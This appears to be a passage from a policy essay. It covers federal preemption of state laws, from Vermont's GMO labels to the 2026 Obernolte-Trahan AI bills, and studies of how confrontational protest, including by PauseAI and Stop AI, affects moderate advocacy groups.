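In New York, the effect so far has been the opposite. The legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53, and the maximum fell to $3 million. Companies had lobbied her hard, and she might have demanded changes in any case, but SB 53 gave her a weaker model to point to. Californians considering SB 53 had little reason to take that drawback into account.

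## National laws that cancel state and local restrictions

Campaigners who cannot get a bill through Congress often try a state legislature, as the supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act did. State legislators usually have fewer constituents than members of Congress and are easier to meet, and voters in some states can pass laws directly by ballot measure. A movement with many volunteers and little money therefore has its best chance of winning at the state level.

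Companies that sell across the country then face rules that differ from state to state. After fighting regulation everywhere, they start asking Congress for one national law to replace the state ones. They need sixty votes in the Senate, so they have to win over some of the senators who favour regulation and the lobbyists those senators listen to. The companies offer national safeguards in exchange for a limit on how strict state laws can be. A lobbyist who accepts gets some protection for people in all fifty states, but organisers in the two or three states with strong laws lose what they spent years winning, often without being consulted.

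The state laws are also why the companies are making an offer at all. If a campaign accepts a weak federal law that cancels them, it loses the pressure most likely to produce a better offer.

Some preemption clauses cancel existing laws, while others only stop new ones. A clause can also take effect years before the federal rules that are supposed to replace the state laws.

### Vermont's food labels

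American farmers have grown genetically engineered maize and soybeans since the 1990s. Most scientific bodies consider food from these crops as safe as any other, but about nine in ten Americans have regularly told pollsters they want it labelled. Campaigners narrowly lost ballot measures to require labels in California in 2012 and Washington State in 2013, after food and seed companies spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the measures. Connecticut and Maine did pass labelling laws, but these would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same.

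In May 2014 Vermont passed a law with no such condition, requiring many packaged foods to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016. Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but a food company's warehouses serve several states, and keeping separate packets for one of them is expensive. In March 2016 General Mills announced it would put the label on its products nationwide, and several other large companies followed.

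The industry had already tried to get rid of Vermont's labelling law without giving anything up. It sued, but a federal judge refused to block the law. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to cancel state labelling laws and leave labelling voluntary. A similar bill got only 48 votes in the Senate in March 2016. With the Vermont deadline three months away, the companies accepted a mandatory national system, which they had fought for years. Senators Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow announced the deal in June, and President Obama signed the bill on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

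Under the federal law, a company could disclose genetic engineering in words, with a symbol, or through a code that shoppers scan with a smartphone. Shoppers comparing products would have to scan each code separately, and those without a smartphone could not scan them. The law set no federal fines. The Food and Drug Administration warned that the law's definition of bioengineered food might leave out oil from engineered soybeans, because refining removes the altered genetic material.

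The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic food businesses, supported the deal. The law protected organic producers' right to advertise their food as not genetically engineered, and it covered thousands of products containing meat that Vermont had exempted. The Center for Food Safety fought it, as did the Organic Consumers Association, whose protesters threw dollar bills onto the Senate floor during a vote to suggest that the biotechnology company Monsanto had bought the senators. A group of organic seed growers left the trade association because it had supported the deal.

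The opponents were right at least about the timing. States lost their power to require labels on the day Obama signed the law, but the Department of Agriculture did not issue its rules until December 2018 and did not require companies to comply until January 2022. Vermonters therefore had mandatory labels for a month and then went more than five years without a requirement, although some companies kept using their labels.

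But the negotiators had told the department to study whether shoppers could use the codes, and to add another option if they could not. Most people in the study had trouble using them. The department responded by letting companies offer the information by text message instead. The Center for Food Safety, which had tried to stop the law, sued to enforce it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the text message option did not solve the problem. In October 2025 an appeals court held that the judge should not have left the electronic disclosure rules in place, and that the department had been wrong to exempt highly refined foods just because nobody could detect altered genes in them.

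If the campaigners had refused the deal, Vermont's label would have stayed in force, and several national brands were already using it. The industry could have tried again in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, but it would still have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The campaigners were in a strong enough position to hold out for words on the packet, or at least for a delay in preemption until the federal rules were ready.

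The companies may have misjudged the effect of the labels they spent money to avoid. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in a 2018 study that opposition to genetically engineered food fell by about 19 per cent in Vermont after the labels appeared, compared with the rest of the country.

### The chemicals law of 2016

A month before he signed the labelling law, Obama signed another law that limited the states. Its preemption clauses had improved considerably during three years of argument. The law rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which had left some 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring tests. In four decades the EPA had restricted only about five of them, and a court had thrown out most of its ban on asbestos. States had filled part of the gap by restricting chemicals such as flame retardants in furniture and BPA, a plastic ingredient, in baby bottles.

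Chemical companies began to want a national law. In May 2013, Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat who had sought a strict law for years, agreed on a compromise with the Republican David Vitter. Lautenberg died two weeks later, and Tom Udall took over the negotiations. EDF, which had helped lead USCAP in the climate fight, worked with the sponsors. It argued that the 1976 law was too weak to keep and that only a bill with Republican support could replace it.

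Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of about 450 organisations, also wanted a new law but attacked the drafts. Attorneys general from California, New York and other states objected to the drafts' limits on their powers. In 2015 a newspaper reported that the electronic file of one draft listed the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, as its source. Udall's office denied that the association had written the bill, but the story helped the critics.

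Under the 2013 version, a state could not adopt a new restriction on a chemical once the EPA had classed it as either a priority for review or a low priority. Existing state restrictions would lapse when the EPA reached its own decision. The March 2015 version protected state restrictions adopted before that year, but it still barred states from acting on a chemical once the EPA began to assess it, and from enforcing rules identical to the federal ones. The following month three Democrats on the committee, Cory Booker, Jeff Merkley and Sheldon Whitehouse, agreed to support the bill after winning changes, including the right of states to enforce identical rules.

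The final law kept state restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016. States must stop making new rules on a priority chemical while the EPA evaluates it, but the pause ends at the EPA's deadline, even if the evaluation is unfinished. The EPA has since missed many of these deadlines, so this time limit has mattered. The first ten chemicals reviewed were exempt from the pause. States can still require companies to report or disclose what they use.

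The outside pressure probably helped, though nobody can say exactly how much of the credit belongs to it and how much to EDF. Many of the changes addressed complaints that the coalition and the attorneys general had made in public, and senators whose votes the sponsors needed could request those specific changes. Barbara Boxer of California, the bill's fiercest opponent in the Senate, bargained for further changes and then supported the final version. EDF had also pressed for improvements, and without its backing the sponsors might have lost Republican support or never had a bill to improve.

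The critics got only part of what they wanted. Neither the old law nor the House version of the new one stopped states from acting while a federal review was unfinished. The Senate version did, and that pause survived because the industry wanted it. In return, the EPA gained much stronger powers, and in 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

Critics of the chemicals bill said from the start that they wanted a federal law, so a senator could win some of them over by changing a clause. The three years of talks also helped. But negotiators settled the labelling bill in the last weeks before a deadline, when there was little time to redraft.

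### The vote against a halt on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local regulation of AI for ten years without setting a federal safety standard in return. In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed making some federal broadband money conditional on states accepting the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children and musicians, agreed with him on a five-year version with exemptions, then changed her mind a day later.

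On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium, but the margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause after the compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and many senators who favoured national rules had no reason to defend a measure that was about to lose.

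The campaign against the moratorium was nevertheless impressive, and included forty attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups and unions. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* AI safety laws describes a petition supporting the campaign. These groups could unite easily because the moratorium offered none of them anything. A populist conservative and a civil rights lawyer could agree that states should be free to pass AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should contain.

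Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In November 2025 House Republicans considered adding it to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). That attempt also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

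The threat may still have had some effect. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Butler's group said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's legislators had been trying to delay or rewrite the law before the lawsuits, and other states passed more AI laws than before, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

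Only Congress could settle the matter, and Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that this would take a bipartisan compromise. Democrats would want federal safeguards in exchange for preemption. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. He eventually found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

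### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and two other members from each party published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its main safety duties applied to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most capable models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that each of these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than fifty people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage.

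The audits went further than anything in SB 53, from which California's legislators had removed an audit requirement. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), every large developer would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. The organisation would have to start its first audit within a year of the law's passage and return every six months. Its auditors would see unredacted records and judge whether the company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government.

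The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The center then had about $15 million.

In exchange, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. Laws that apply to everybody, such as civil rights laws, would remain in force, and people could still sue over defective products. According to the sponsors' document, the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. States would be unable to enforce their laws in either case, and Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between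 federalizing a law and preempting it.

The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the sections on safety plans and audits would expire on the same day. Supporters could present the expiry as a safeguard for the states, since Congress would have to reconsider the subject. But preemption would begin at once, and the audits could begin as much as a year later, so the states might give up their powers for three years in return for only two years of audits. When the three years ended, AI companies could ask Congress to renew the preemption without the audits.

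### The campaign in Massachusetts

Opponents began campaigning before the draft appeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group connected to the Public First election network, joined Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the youth group Encode and others in a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor a bill that banned state AI laws. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed it by its formal launch, MacKenzie reported in *Voters Warn Trahan*. Three days before the draft appeared, ARI announced advertisements telling Trahan's constituents to call her office, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

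A critical column in MASSterList, a Massachusetts political newsletter, describes one of them. "Amazing Grace" plays over headlines about chatbots that allegedly led a boy to kill himself or advised a gunman at a school. Viewers are then told to ask Trahan not to block state safeguards.

This was misleading, because the draft expressly protected state laws on the use of AI products. A state could still have made a company liable for what its chatbot told a child. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), acknowledged in the Boston Globe that the draft did not ban every state AI law. But ARI also made a more serious legal argument, that the clause was so broad that companies would use it in court against laws the draft's sponsors never meant to touch. For example, a law requiring developers to train chatbots not to encourage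 suicide regulates both a product and how a company develops it, and a judge would have to decide which mattered more.

The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also objected to the preemption. So did 203 state legislators from 42 states, in a letter that a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organised with ARI, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). State legislators of both parties have an interest in keeping their powers. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported criticism from progressives in Trahan's own state.

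A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out, saying it could not be the basis for a productive discussion. Republican leaders were not enthusiastic either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but planned to look to a committee chairman, rather than Obernolte, for a bill.

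### Whether to punish the offer

Leicht thinks the safety groups treated a useful offer as an attack. The draft contained a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and gave the federal testing centre money it badly needed. He accepts that someone could weigh all this and still oppose the draft, but he objects that ARI's advertisements never mentioned the safety provisions.

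He doubts that the draft would have passed anyway, so he worries less about losing it than about what other politicians learned from the episode. A member of Congress might care a great deal about dangerous AI but disagree with the safety groups about copyright or jobs. If she expects an advertising campaign against her for proposing a compromise, she may avoid the subject.

Leicht attributes the response partly to the very broad alliance the groups had built to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state laws. Most of its members would never trade state powers for rules about frontier models. A child-safety group, for example, gets little from an audit of whether a model could help build a weapon. He also believes the safety groups expect the terms to keep improving as more voters worry about AI, and therefore want to defeat early deals quickly.

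In public, the opponents mostly argued that the trade itself was bad. Carson said the draft turned a floor into a federal ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation called tying states' hands "a generational mistake" in its statement, because states had protected people while Congress stalled. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* made a similar point about Congress's record. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He also told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that states should continue to lead.

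Ted Lieu, a leader of the Democratic commission, came closest to promising a better deal. He said the commission would have its own plan by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority. Planning for a majority was sensible in June 2026, five months before an election in which the president's party could expect to lose seats.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had no campaign to defend, also opposed the draft. He considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. His judgement suggests that the groups could have refused the draft for good reasons, even if the advertisements gave voters poor ones.

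### The bill of 23 July

Seven weeks after the draft appeared, the same six members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House. It included only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department and left out, among other things, the provisions on workers. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national rules based on the level of risk.

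The new preemption clause was much narrower. In the text that the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan published (2026), it covers only three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States could still pass laws to protect children from AI systems. The California law on training data, which the June draft would have cancelled, appears to survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

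The narrower clause still covers the laws that AI safety groups had worked hardest for. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a court might read "new" as sparing existing laws, even though the summary suggests the sponsors wanted to cancel them. The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress repealed it.

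The safety provisions also changed. Large developers would face a yearly audit of whether they had complied with their plans. Only "very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

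Several critics changed their position. Encode had helped run the petition against Trahan, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction". Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, and Leicht said it was worth pursuing. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects these statements and leaves out less favorable ones. In August, in Fortune (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI urged Congress to act but did not endorse every provision.

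Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, it acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation and sent their complaints to the Labor Department, so the sponsors probably lost that section when they kept only the Commerce parts.

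The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, supported the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Preemption would take effect even if the rules were late, a problem similar to the one Vermont's campaigners faced.

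The revision is fair evidence that refusing the June draft worked. Trahan's office said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption in response to feedback. But the sponsors had invited comments from the start, and quieter objections from the AFL-CIO or Bullock might have produced the same changes as ARI's advertisements. Some supporters also cited that summer's alarming incidents involving AI models as a reason to act.

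None of the original sponsors withdrew, which counts against Leicht's fear that the campaign would frighten politicians away. But in September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only the same six sponsors. That record would not show members who considered joining and decided against it.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a national law on frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act was in committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The administration was still trying to act without a statute. In July the Federal Trade Commission had asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override parts of laws like Colorado's original one. No court had endorsed that theory.

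The Democrats' victory in November shifted the negotiations in the states' favour. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published a new outline that called for "floor preemption". The federal law would override only state laws that protected people less than it did. In June she had proposed to stop states from regulating AI development at all. The opponents had therefore been right to expect better terms within a few months, but much of the improvement was due to an election result they could not have counted on.

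Better terms for the states also make the bargain less attractive to the companies. They wanted a national law mainly to escape stricter rules in places like California and New York, and a federal floor leaves those rules in place. They might still accept one because it would clarify their federal duties, or because they fear a harsher law from a Democratic Congress. But the bill would need sixty votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has insisted on "one Federal Standard". Even if it passed, courts would probably have to decide whether a state law that demanded fewer audits but imposed larger fines was more protective than the federal one.

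## How confrontational protest affects moderate groups and their bills

*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours in August 2026, while AI safety groups were still arguing over the FRONTIER Act. A member of Congress who heard about the protest might have found people asking for yearly audits reasonable by comparison, or she might have decided that everyone who worries about AI is much the same and stopped taking calls from the safety groups' lobbyists.

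A radical group can raise or lower support for more moderate groups in the same cause, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Support can rise because the moderates look sensible by comparison, or fall because people blame them for what the radicals did. The same protest can have both effects because people react to it differently.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, looked for the effect in the accounts of civil rights organisations. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest, he tracked donations to the seven major groups through the 1950s and 1960s. White donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as other groups became more confrontational, whereas a white backlash against militancy should have reduced those donations. Some militant groups did badly, including the Student Nonviolent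 Coordinating Committee, which lost many of its white donors after it adopted the slogan "Black Power" in 1966.

Haines's later reference article, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicals by how far outsiders see their aims, language and tactics as legitimate. A group can therefore become moderate without changing, if a more alarming one appears. Martin Luther King's organisation counted as radical beside the NAACP in the early 1960s, but looked much safer to white donors a few years later.

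Donations are fairly strong evidence of support, since giving money costs more than answering a pollster, but we can't tell from them why the donors gave. The moderates' income might have risen because television showed police attacking peaceful marchers, or because donors expected civil rights laws to pass. The large donors were also foundations and companies that could tell one civil rights group from another, which most voters may not be able to do.

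### Separating tactics from demands

An experiment can deal with the first problem by deciding at random who hears about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 1,116 and 1,656 American participants. Each participant read about and rated one group, then did the same for a second. The description of the second group was always the same, so any difference in its ratings had to come from what participants had read about the first.

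The first group's demands varied independently of its tactics. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and held peaceful demonstrations.

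Average support for this second group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among people who had read about the marchers. In the other experiment, on animal rights, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale after radical tactics and 5.01 after peaceful ones. Both effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

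In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Someone who cares about the whole movement might accept that trade-off, but it would be a strange choice for a group that also wants to lobby for its own bill.

Extreme demands helped the moderate group much less than extreme tactics did. In the climate experiment, the demands had no detectable effect on any rating of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify with it slightly more but did not measurably raise support for it. These results offer little evidence for campaigners' common hope that a bold demand will make a compromise look modest to the public by comparison, so that a call to ban advanced AI, for example, would help the people asking for audits.

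Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method encouraged participants to contrast the two groups. Participants read about them within minutes of each other, under different names, and nobody claimed that the groups were secretly allied, as opponents would in a real campaign. The climate data also gave a slight indication that participants associated the moderate group with the radical one. Radical tactics made participants think that other people supported the moderate group more, but once the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect on participants' own support was negative.

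### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The British group Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In the week of 7 November 2022, its activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a protest research organisation, knew the dates in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey the same people before and after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second.

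Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older environmental group with conventional methods, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The share of people who had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87 to 92 per cent. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most were more likely to become supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is consistent with a contrast effect between the two groups.

However, the surveys had no comparison group, and the annual UN climate summit opened the day before the protests. Support for climate policies rose more than support for Friends of the Earth did, and Social Change Lab attributes most of that rise to the summit. It argues that the summit can't explain the link with Just Stop Oil, because people who became more aware of the group did not become more supportive of climate policies. This is reasonable, but someone who started following environmental news that fortnight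 could have noticed both organisations without changing her mind about policy. The first survey had also just asked everyone about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast.

People who already disliked moderate climate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while sympathisers tended to become more supportive. The trend was weak, but it can still hurt a bill that needs votes from both parties, because the added opposition can outweigh the added support.

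### Winning attention and losing sympathy

Groups keep using confrontational tactics because they attract coverage. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted mentions in British newspapers over three years and found that Just Stop Oil got considerably more than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 a peaceful climate march in London attracted at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet the newspapers wrote more about Just Stop Oil that month.

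Much of this coverage was hostile. Only about 14 per cent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, and journalists quoted the activists less often over time. When the researchers asked 250 people in July 2023 what the group wanted, 17 gave a reasonably accurate answer. In a separate national survey, 16 per cent viewed the group favourably.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff call this problem the activist's dilemma. They ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after reading about protests that harmed others or caused severe disruption. Two of the three also ran the experiments on moderate groups. The findings are compatible because a protest can lower support for the people who carry it out and still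 raise support for a calmer group that the public sees as separate.

It is less clear whether the damage spreads to the rest of the movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not against the climate movement. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in one experiment and 455 in another. A radical group raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise the same grievances so that both can benefit from the attention the radicals attract, though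 that would also make it easier for opponents to treat them as one group.

### From public opinion to legislators

All of these studies measure public opinion of a group or a cause, and none tracks what happens to a bill. A four-point rise in goodwill towards a lobbying organisation might influence a senator, but only if she noticed it and cared about it more than she cares about donors, party leaders and the voters whom the protest annoyed. She might also react to the protest directly, whatever the public thinks.

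In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a housing protest in their own municipality. The protest had either 10 or 500 participants, who either chanted peacefully or included some people squatting in an empty house and disturbing the neighbours. The politicians were more willing to listen to the peaceful protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party. A large crowd made them more likely to talk to party colleagues and to want police there, but no more likely to meet the protesters.

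Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful group, but right-wing politicians were much less willing to listen to the squatters. Leuschner attributes this difference to politicians responding to people who might vote for them. If American senators behave the same way, disruption will do little harm with those who already support a restriction and more with those a lobbyist still needs to reach sixty votes.

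The American results are more favourable to disruption. In *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, Druckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025) showed protest scenarios to citizens, people in civic organisations and public officials. Violent protests lowered approval but made people more responsive on policy. Among nonviolent protests, only those by Black protesters had that effect on policy, even though they received less approval than those by white protesters. An official can apparently dislike protesters and still feel a need to address their complaint.

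Neither experiment included a moderate group lobbying at the same time, so we can't tell from them how protest would affect one. Participants were also asked about an imaginary protest, and their answers don't commit anyone to a vote.

In 2023, the Conservative government decided to issue new oil and gas licences, while the opposition Labour Party proposed to stop them. A minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", a deliberate use of guilt by association, and Labour's leaders responded by calling the group "pathetic". Public opinion moved against a ban on new licences that summer, then back by early 2025. Labour won the 2024 election and kept its policy, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory and stopped its protests.

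Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group did not turn the public against climate policy, because most people did not know what it was demanding. That doesn't quite follow. Voters who did not know the demand could still turn against a ban because ministers linked it to people they disliked. But the shift in opinion came mostly from Conservative voters, who were also hearing that Britain needed its own gas because of the war in Ukraine, and it did not last.

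The protests made the licences a bigger issue. Newspaper articles about the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. As the researchers say, it is impossible to know whether either party would have chosen a different policy without the protests. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, but not to Just Stop Oil.

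The government also cited Just Stop Oil to justify new laws against disruptive protest. In a 2023 survey, only 29 per cent of people favoured prison for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a later poll a majority approved of harsh sentences for Just Stop Oil's members. The police have used the new laws mainly against that group, but the laws also apply to every other campaign, including those that opposed its methods.

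### PauseAI and Stop AI

The two best-known AI protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, use different methods. PauseAI wants a moratorium on developing the most powerful AI systems, and it forbids members to do anything illegal in its name. Its supporters write to legislators and hold small, orderly protests. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has used civil disobedience. In February 2025 police arrested several of its supporters who had chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco office after activist threat raises alarm*.

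On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices in the city. An employee told colleagues that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Stop AI identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, who had announced hours earlier that he was no longer a member. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

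Both groups condemned violence. Stop AI distanced itself from Kirchner and said it was "deeply committed to nonviolence". But its statement also said "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a commenter in an online discussion, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, called inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. PauseAI's American branch said its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". It also disclosed that it had held a joint protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, before he helped to found Stop AI. The protest was lawful and PauseAI had organised most of it, but the disclosure gave anyone who wanted to link the two groups a specific event to cite.

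Some critics blamed a much wider group of people. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* attributed the episode to "AI Doomerism", a dismissive name for the belief that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Many of the researchers and lobbyists who hold that belief had never been to a protest.

After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) grouped PauseAI and Stop AI together as anti-AI groups facing questions. Stop AI replied that it had removed Kirchner and another founder the year before. The headline named PauseAI even though that group bans breaking the law.

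### Can moderates keep their distance?

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* predicted something like this months before the lockdown. He accepts that radical protest can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct, which he thinks is very unlikely in AI safety. Most people outside a small circle of experts don't know the field, so a visible protest may be the first thing they learn about it. Protesters and policy organisations may also share funders, and Trump administration officials were already watching where the money came from. He therefore wants funders and established organisations to stay out of movement-building altogether. He also expects a broad movement to get stuck on outdated demands or drift towards other causes.

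Confrontational protest probably does less to help a moderate group that few voters have heard of. A voter who doesn't know Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation can't compare them with protesters who chain themselves to a door. The British survey supports this, since half the population already backed Friends of the Earth before the gantry protests. The contrast may work better in Congress, where staff know the lobbyists personally, although they are also the people most likely to hear that moderate and confrontational groups share donors.

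The evidence is weaker for his broader conclusion that any popular movement would taint the experts. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a group that marched peacefully for an extreme demand did not reduce support for the moderates. In 2025, critics blamed the wider field for an alleged threat of violence, but people can turn violent even without a mass movement to join. A larger movement might attract more such people, but it might also have more members able to notice them and warn others.

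Leicht also worries that politicians will dismiss genuine public concern if they learn that funders helped to organise it. He points to the 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, when senators believed the opposition was real. But organised groups had campaigned openly against that moratorium, and the Senate still removed it almost unanimously. Senators seem to have tolerated some organising, at least by unions and child-safety groups with their own members.

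Activists also dispute that caution has worked. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that support into action. He argues that insiders who regard some AI companies as "good guys" let the industry set the terms. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, thought a brief PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore. He said that to put pressure on a company, you have to come every day and be "actually annoying". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. The group decided that its direct action had failed, but moderate groups working on the same problem gained ground and the government changed some of its policies.

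These replies do more to explain why people protest than to show that moderates can escape the blame. Rogers herself says that violence can make a whole movement feel "tarnished". Insulate Britain also had a demand that existing charities could take straight to ministers, whereas a moratorium on advanced AI is much further from anything the AI safety lobbyists have put before Congress.

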